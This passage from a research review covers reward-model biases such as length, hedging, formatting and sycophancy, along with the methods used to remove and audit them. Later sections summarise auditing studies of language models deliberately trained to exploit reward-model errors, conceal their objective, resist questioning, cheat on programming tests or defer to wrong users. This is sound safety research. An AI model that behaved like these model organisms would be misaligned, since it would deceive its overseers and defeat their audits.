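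*One Bias After Another* classifies length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, and agreement and model style as high-complexity ones. To test this split, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two groups of activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. For verbose and concise answers, the classifiers' AUC fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77. Agreement with correct users and agreement with incorrect users were hard to distinguish even before the removal, with an AUC of 0.49–0.77. A single direction apparently covers both kinds of agreement, so removing it removes both.

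The comparison sets a harder task for agreement than for length. A classifier can separate long answers from short ones without information about their quality, but separating justified agreement from sycophancy requires information about who is right. If the researchers had looked for a direction that separates needed detail from padding, length might have looked complex too. The split between simple and complex attributes may therefore reflect how often an attribute deserves its reward as much as how the model represents it.

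The evidence on model style is weaker. The researchers measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37. But removing one direction reduced the AUC for style to 0.53–0.62, about as low as for length. The paper's better argument is that style is hard to separate from content and varies with the prompt, so a single correction is unlikely to work for every answer.

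### Switching off sparse features

If a direction mixes a bias with useful information, removing smaller parts might do less damage. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tried this on reward models' preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 formatted answers and copies with only the markup removed. For each SAE feature, the researchers calculated the average increase in activity from the plain version to the formatted one (μ) and the standard deviation of that increase (σ). After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, they ranked the features by

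μ / (σ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The top features respond to formatting both strongly and consistently. The researchers set ten of them to zero and replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. They searched only the first ten layers, because their SAEs came from the underlying language model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers poorly.

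They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which varies the formatting of correct and incorrect answers. The table gives average accuracy.

| | Correct answer has better formatting (Easy) | Same formatting (Normal) | Incorrect answer has better formatting (Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| After | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

The 7.3-point gain on the Hard split came with a 5.1-point loss on the Easy split. A successful removal should produce a loss there, because formatting had been helping the models choose the correct answer. The 1.0-point loss on the Normal split is a better measure of harm. A model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three splits, but the gap between Easy and Hard only narrowed from 42 points to 30, so most of the bias must lie outside the ten features.

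Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary because a simpler edit badly damaged accuracy. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer reduced overall accuracy to 48–60%. In one Skywork model it reversed the bias, with accuracy falling from 88.9% to 20.8% on the Easy split and rising from 47.3% to 81.5% on the Hard split. But this edit subtracts the same vector from every answer, formatted or not. Just before a linear head, that would shift every score equally and leave comparisons unchanged, so the damage must come from how later layers respond to the edit. Projection subtracts only each answer's component along the direction, and it caused much less harm in *One Bias After Another*. A fair comparison would test projection and sparse features on the same layers and the same bias.

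Sparse features can also function differently in different models. The features found in the Skywork model reduced formatting bias in five others, but in one of them, Tulu, accuracy on the Normal split fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. An auditor who reuses a list of features from another model should therefore repeat the accuracy tests.

### Holding neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues report that CIRM, which holds format-related neurons at their median values, avoids the usual trade-off between cases where a bias helps and cases where it hurts. But the effects were small. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. On RewardBench pairs in which the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks, both models did slightly worse with CIRM. An edit that removes little of a bias will also reduce accuracy little where the bias helps,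 so the absence of a trade-off is weak evidence that the edit removed the right part.

A plain length penalty of 0.001 points per character had larger effects. It raised FsfairX's accuracy to 59.6% on the Hard split but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% on the Easy split. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 73.0% with the length penalty and 71.2% with the neuron edit.

Shinoda and colleagues used each reward model to label preference pairs, then trained language models on them by direct preference optimisation. With GRM's labels, the neuron edit raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. After adjusting for length, the penalty did better, at 44.5% against 41.9% for the edit. The judge may favour long answers, or the penalty may have removed useful detail, and these two win rates aren't enough to tell which.

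### Editing the reward head for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the reward head and choose the edits separately for each new dataset. They train an SAE-style network in which one feature represents each of several named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. Measured differences between answers and controlled rewrites teach each feature its meaning. If z is the feature's value, the direction to remove is C = Cov(h, z), and the edited head is

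w′ = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C,

apart from a small constant in the denominator. With λ = 1, this is the projection used in *One Bias After Another*, with a different way of finding the direction. It makes w′·C zero, so the new reward has no covariance with the feature on the data used to calculate C. Like ArmoRM's verbosity correction, it removes the covariance whether or not the attribute deserved its reward. To limit the damage, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out data within a fixed budget.

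For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly each varies with the reward and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top edit or combines several. This requires answers and scores but no preference labels.

Combining edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard split, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the human choice, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. These gains are large for an edit to a single layer, but the first two tests contain only cases where style favors the wrong response. A model that overcorrected and now penalized good formatting would also do well on them. Reporting the Easy and Normal splits, as Sun and colleagues did, would help rule this out.

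When the researchers removed each feature's decoder direction instead of C, the gains from a single edit shrank from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about 0.5 on each test. In an SAE-based audit, a feature can therefore be useful for detecting an attribute even if its decoder direction is a poor guide to what should be removed. The decoder direction describes how to rebuild the activations, while C describes everything that varies with the feature, including parts of the same concept that the SAE has spread over other features.

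The researchers also trained language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward increased its average answer length from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited reward increased it to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from the model trained with the edited reward as less verbose, less sycophantic and slightly better overall (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). For a Llama model, the edited reward also led to less verbose and less sycophantic answers, and quality was the same with either reward.

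### How one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) examines what a language model learns once a bias has gone from the reward. By the covariance formula given earlier for idealised training, removing a length term with weight g changes the average of any other attribute j by

−g · Cov(length, j) / (KL penalty strength).

Suppose g and the penalty strength are both 1, and length has a covariance of −0.5 with confidence because hedging takes extra words. Removing the length term then raises average confidence by 0.5, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed, because the reward for length had been lowering confidence.

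The same formula applies to true quality, so the outcome depends on how attributes vary together in the answers of the language model being trained. The table adapts the paper's proof to this example by reversing the sign of the covariance between length and confidence. The reward model, the removal and the audit data are the same in all four cases.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
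|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In all four cases, the audit shows that the weight on length has dropped from 1 to 0 and no other weight has changed. The cases differ only in the starting language model, so the audit cannot distinguish their results.

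### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To look for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer and trained four copies at each of three values of λ. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open trivia questions (TriviaQA), where the model also stated its confidence.

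| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence for predicting correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
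| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but with λ = 8 the model was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must be responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the change a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

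The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so most of the increase in calibration error comes from the drop in accuracy. The penalty may have taught the model to leave out reasoning it needed, which would lower accuracy without any pressure to sound confident. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the trained model's reward depended more on stated confidence. The size of the damage is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The penalty was also not fitted to a measured bias. Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised verbose solutions in the matched maths test, so some of the harm may come from overcorrection.

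Other correlated attributes could cause the same problem. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it didn't measurably do so in the training experiment.

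*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed an improvement in the optimised language model but did not track a stated list of other biases. The later BiasReducer experiments come closer because they measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy after training, but those results don't include confidence or factual accuracy.

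### Checks to run after a removal

An auditor can combine these experiments into four checks:

1. **The target bias.** Repeat the matched-pair test on new prompts and wording, and measure the association among answers to the same prompt. Include cases where the attribute deserves its reward, such as needed detail or agreement with a correct user. As a control, remove a random direction that changes the scores by a similar amount.
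2. **The other listed biases.** Run the same tests for every attribute on the auditor's list, including length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum.
3. **Accuracy and scale.** Report accuracy separately for pairs in which the attribute favours the better answer, favours the worse one, or is equal in both. Set the acceptable loss in advance and apply it to each model. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after, and if it has changed, rescale the edited scores before comparing training runs.
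4. **Behaviour under optimisation.** Use the original and edited rewards for best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from at least two different language models. Measure all the listed biases in the resulting answers, and have a judge that played no part in the reward assess their quality.

If training is too expensive, the auditor can sample answers from the starting language model and weight each one by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the KL penalty strength. The weighted averages estimate the averages after idealised training, but they are unreliable when training would favour answers that the starting model rarely produces.

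If quality falls, the auditor should repeat the comparison with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. An improvement at any of these strengths means the full correction went too far. If none helps, the removed part probably contained information about quality, and the auditor needs a decomposition that separates that information from the bias.

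## Does decomposition detect more than whole-model tests?

No published study appears to have compared how well auditors find the same proxies in a decomposed reward model and an ordinary one trained on the same data. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns language models rather than reward models. It suggests that whole-model tests can detect familiar biases involving length, confidence and agreement, and that examining a model's parts is most useful for explaining a fault that a test has already found. Decomposition may be better at detecting proxies whose effects cancel out or are spread over many parts, but no experiment has measured this.

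### The nearest matched comparison

*From Constitutions to Control* comes closest in design. It fitted neural and rubric-based reward models to the same preference labels, for a task in which a language model recommends one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels towards the gender stereotype, then used each reward model to select answers for fine-tuning. With neural reward models, the fine-tuned model's recommendations became more stereotyped as the bias in the labels grew, and the effect carried over to film recommendations. With rubric-based reward models, the recommendations barely changed.

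This experiment measured how much bias reached the language model, not how easily an auditor could find it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does not measure ease of detection either. It reports that separating causal from non-causal information makes a reward model less sensitive to length and sycophancy, which is evidence that the separation helps prevent bias.

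The rubric experiments do include one fault that anyone could have spotted by reading the list of weights. The researchers fitted rubric weights to the preferences of Gemma 3 12B, which had judged answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

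But the rubric covered sycophancy only because its authors had listed it. The sycophancy score also came from a behavioural comparison, in which a grader checked how the answer changed when the prompt left out the user's opinion. A whole-model test using the same comparison would probably have found the fault too.

### Length, confidence and agreement

For all three attributes, tests that use only scores have already found large effects.

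| Attribute | Found by whole-model tests | Added by examining the parts | Main limit of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A preference for long answers in some models and a penalty on long correct ones in others | The location of much of the bias, and length proxies that a penalty offsets | Removing them can also remove exempt use |
| Confidence | A large penalty for hedging, even on questions the model can't answer | A useful signal hidden beneath the penalty | A feature may track wording rather than confidence |
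| Agreement | Higher scores for agreeing with users who are wrong | Some of the features involved | No single direction separates justified agreement from sycophancy |

Length bias takes the least computation to test, since the sample of 784 pairs calculated earlier needs only 1,568 scores. Decomposition can then help with the repair. In *One Bias After Another*, removing one direction showed where most of the length bias was in three reward models.

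Building decomposition into the reward model can make it less accurate, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with a two-headed reward model that separates length from the rest of the score. Its overall accuracy fell, and its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Balancing the lengths in the training data did similar damage, so the problem may come from removing the influence of length rather than from the decomposition.

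Confidence is the best example of something that scores alone did not reveal. Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Llama-8B exposed a useful signal about whether the model could answer the question. Its strong preference for direct answers had apparently hidden that signal.

Decomposition has added least for agreement, where an auditor most needs help telling a fault from exempt use. The agreement direction in the tested reward models covered both, so finding it did not isolate the fault. To do that, the auditor still has to run a whole-model test that varies whether the user is right.

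### The cost of finding a readable part

An auditor can examine the length component only after finding it. Liu and colleagues, who built the reward-head editor BiasReducer, measured how hard it is to find such features with an ordinary SAE. For each attribute, they chose the feature that best matched measured differences between answers, such as the difference in word count. On new data, the average correlation was only 0.26, a squared correlation of about 0.07. Training the features to match the named attributes raised the average correlation to 0.55, but it fell to 0.17 when the researchers left the measured differences out of training and kept the other guidance.

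To get a readable length feature, the auditor had to name length, measure it and write controlled examples of it. A whole-model test requires the same work. Once the features exist, however, screening a new dataset takes relatively few answers. With 100 answers per subset, BiasReducer chose the same edits as with the full dataset in 89% of trials, and with 200 in 97%.

BiasReducer also provides some support for measuring both association and influence. On one benchmark, ranking edits by both covariance with the reward and size of effect selected the most useful edit in 86% of cases, compared with 71–74% for either measure alone. This comparison tests which edit improves accuracy, which is not quite the same as testing which attribute is a proxy.

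Decomposition also requires training an SAE, for which *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used about 16 million tokens per layer. The features then have to be interpreted, and Zhang and colleagues found that SARM had too many to interpret by hand. A developer can reuse this work across many audits of the same model, but an outsider checking one model for one bias cannot.

Finding unlisted attributes doesn't necessarily require decomposing the model either. *RewardExplainer* uses only scores and rewritten answers, and its open-ended explanations passed the two-way rewriting test about twice as often as those of an earlier method restricted to a fixed list of attributes (19–23%).

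### Sparse features and simple probes

Another test of a decomposition is whether its parts detect a property better than a probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on activations from two language models, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as identifying whether a headline appeared on a front page.

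Their main test imitates a practitioner who can try several methods. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on new data. They then repeated the process with SAE-based probes among the options. If SAE probes are useful, the average score should rise. An SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average score on new data fell slightly.

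Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no meaningful advantage when data was poor, even though one might expect a few meaningful features to be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activations. They tested SAEs with as few as two training examples, with one class much rarer than the other, and with up to half the labels changed. SAEs also often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature identified "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French.

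The measured advantage of SAE probes depended heavily on the baseline. In one comparison, SAE probes that used only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's highest value across the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Without that last comparison, an auditor would have credited the SAE with a benefit that came mostly from reading more tokens.

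The study also includes a case much like a proxy audit. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one SAE feature distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, yet it was active mainly on punctuation. The researchers found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. They made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by applying it to 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

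Kantamneni and colleagues do see an advantage in separate features. A probe gives one direction for the whole task, while an SAE can show several independent reasons for a prediction. In a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, a single SAE feature did much better than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. This matters for reward models, which also learn from faulty labels. But the feature's overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

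*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested reward models themselves and reached a more favourable conclusion about feature decomposition. On reworded answers from Anthropic's harmlessness data, a classifier using one model's SAE features was 92.7% accurate, while a linear probe on its raw activations (49.2%) and a classifier using PCA directions (48.6%) did no better than guessing.

The comparison may understate the baselines. The classifiers received the absolute difference between two answers on each activation. Kantamneni and colleagues object to a similar step, taking the maximum of each activation separately, because individual activations usually have no meaning of their own. The PCA classifier was also only 34.5% accurate at detecting the corrupted model's trigger word, while guessing would give 50%. This is possibly because the random split put an original pair in the training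 set and its nearly identical altered copy in the test set. A classifier that memorised the original would then mislabel the copy.

The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raw activations detected rewording with 68–82% accuracy there, and SAE features with 79–96%. SAE features may well be better at spotting altered inputs, but this does not show that they would be better at finding a standing preference for length or agreement.

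### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a blind test in which human auditors examined a language model rather than a reward model. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these errors and trained it not to reveal why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour.

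Four teams tried to explain its odd behaviour:

| Team | Access | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data and SAEs | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Model outputs only | Not found after more than 14 | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all had the training data, in which one document in 10,000 discussed the invented errors. Team 3 could have examined the weights but used only the model's outputs and the data. It started the model's answers with a fake private note, noticed that some continuations mentioned reward models, and was about to search the data for that term when another clue led it to the documents. The game is therefore better evidence for giving auditors the training data than for giving them SAEs.

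Team 1's time may also overstate how quickly SAEs work. The organisers had planned a single SAE team, but after one member found the documents in 90 minutes, they put that person and anyone who had seen the solution in one team and everyone else in another. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest person in a larger group.

Marks and colleagues later tried to reproduce the discovery without an SAE. They used the sentence that the successful auditor had given the model as a query to search the training data, measuring similarity with a small embedding model. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. The auditor had looked through almost 200 SAE features to find the relevant one.

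SAEs did better when the investigation started from an example of the odd behaviour rather than a description of it. Searching the data with a chocolate-filled recipe usually failed because the key documents discussed AI systems, not cooking. The SAE could still link the recipe to those documents because a feature for reward-model errors was active on both. Decomposition could help a reward-model audit in cases like this, since an auditor may have an answer with a strangely high score and not know what caused it.

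*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. Two methods that used unusual prompts got the model to reveal its objective, but both failed almost completely after the researchers trained it to resist questioning. One SAE feature was still active when the model exploited various reward-model errors. But in the original Llama it was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry, so its usual label might not have led an auditor to the objective. The researchers did not run a blind auditing game to test this.

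Auditors with internal access can use methods other than an SAE. *Diff Mining* (2026) used differences in logits, the values a language model gives to each possible next token, to find what the model had learned from fine-tuning. In the auditing-game setting, the method found "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", which are both on the list of invented errors.

### AuditBench

Four human teams are too few to compare methods reliably. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses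 per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, none of which examined activations, had a second language model write many varied prompts and collect the responses. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points. SAEs provided little benefit on average for any type of model.

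SAEs helped in one case. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed it features about AI governance. It did better still with two of the tools that wrote varied prompts, finding the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

Longer conversations helped the agent detect deference to users, the behaviour closest to sycophancy. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs by default and in 41 of 64 when it could read the results of Petri, an automated tool that tests models in conversations of several turns. But Petri's results also distracted the agent from other behaviours, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

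Some failures came from how the agent used the evidence. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the same features, so the results depend on the agent's skill with SAEs as well as the value of SAEs.

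It is unclear how far these findings apply to reward models. The best prompting tools in AuditBench worked by getting a language model to generate revealing text, and an ordinary reward model doesn't generate text. But a reward model will score any answer an auditor submits and hasn't been trained to resist questioning, so whole-model tests should be easier. Decomposition should be easier too, because a linear reward head gives every last-layer feature a known weight.

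### Can a proxy matter without showing in the scores?

The case for examining a reward model's parts is that whole-model tests can miss masked proxies. In the length-penalty example, an ordinary padding test can miss the reward for elaboration. The impossibility theorem described earlier also shows that no purely behavioural definition of proxy use can have all four desirable properties.

But the language model learns only from scores, so a proxy can influence training only if it changes the scores of some answers. In the length-penalty example, comparing answers of equal length would reveal the reward for lists. An auditor can also train a language model briefly on the reward and test its answers, which will reveal the proxies it learned to exploit.

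The practical disagreement is therefore about how much searching it takes. With 20 attributes, an auditor looking for cancelling effects would have to test 190 pairs. At 784 comparisons each, that is about 149,000 comparisons, and there are another 1,140 groups of three. The component search developed for linear models considers every weighted combination at once, using the same data. This shortens the search considerably if the parts separate the attributes reasonably well, but the auditor may finish sooner and still miss the proxy if the parts mix the attributes or the reconstruction error contains the proxy.

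### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would plant the same proxies in matched reward models and ask auditors to find them. The experimenters could score answers with an existing reward model, add a bonus for each planted attribute, and draw preference labels from the totals using the Bradley–Terry formula. A bonus of 0.5 would make an otherwise equal answer win 62% of the time, so the experimenters would know the strength of each planted preference.

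*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows a simple way to plant an agreement proxy. It added "Yes, you are right." to a set share of training answers, 40% in one example. A fixed phrase is easy to find, so the experiment should include harder cases:

- **Single:** one phrase that expresses agreement earns the bonus.
- **Distributed:** ten different ways of agreeing earn it, each on a different kind of prompt.
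- **Cancelled:** lists earn points and length loses them, so that length and reward are uncorrelated on the audit prompts but correlated on a held-back set.

The two reward models in each pair would start from the same language model and train on the same labels, but one would have an ordinary reward head and the other a decomposed one. The experimenters would use double rewrites to check that both had learned the planted preferences about equally strongly. Otherwise, auditors might do better on one model because its proxies had a larger effect on the reward.

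One group of auditors would receive only the ordinary model's scores, a second would also receive an SAE fitted to that model after training, a third would receive the decomposed model with its parts, and a fourth would receive only the decomposed model's scores. Comparing the last two groups would separate the benefit of seeing the parts from any effect of the different training. All groups would have the same working time and compute. The study should report results both with and without the compute used to train the SAE, since a developer may already have one.

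Counting only successes would reward auditors for guessing. AuditBench allowed ten guesses per run, so at a 58% success rate, as few as 6% of the individual guesses may have been right. In about 25% of the open-ended audits in *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If every audit independently had that chance of a false report, ten audits of one model would produce at least one false report 94% of the time.

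The experiment therefore needs reward models with nothing planted in them, and genuine signs of quality that an auditor might mistake for proxies. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested its audit this way. The audit caught a planted token in both versions of the test and flagged none of 112 genuine quality criteria. But its statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 known nuisance criteria, and a separate judgement of what each criterion measured was needed to identify the rest. A test that seldom flags anything will raise few false alarms, so the experiment should report false alarms together with recall, the share of planted proxies that auditors find.

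An auditor may also find a real bias that the experimenters did not plant. Before counting the finding as a false alarm, the experimenters should test it with new rewrites. If the suspected feature changes the score, the finding belongs in a separate category.

The experiment would need about 167 independent planted proxies per group to detect a difference in recall between 50% and 65% with 80% power. With four proxies in each reward model, that is about 42 models per group, which is practical with AI auditors but not with human teams. Auditing the same model repeatedly would make the estimate for that model more precise but would not add new proxies.

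Finally, the experimenters would train language models on the rewards and see which of the missed proxies changed the models' answers. If auditors who could inspect the parts found more of the distributed and cancelled proxies at the same false-alarm rate, and those additional proxies affected training, that would be strong evidence for decomposition. If both groups found the single and distributed proxies equally often, and the cancelled proxies that only the parts revealed had no effect after training, whole-model tests would be the better use of the budget. If the parts helped only when auditors already knew which attribute to look for, developers should run whole-model tests on every reward model and decompose only those that fail.
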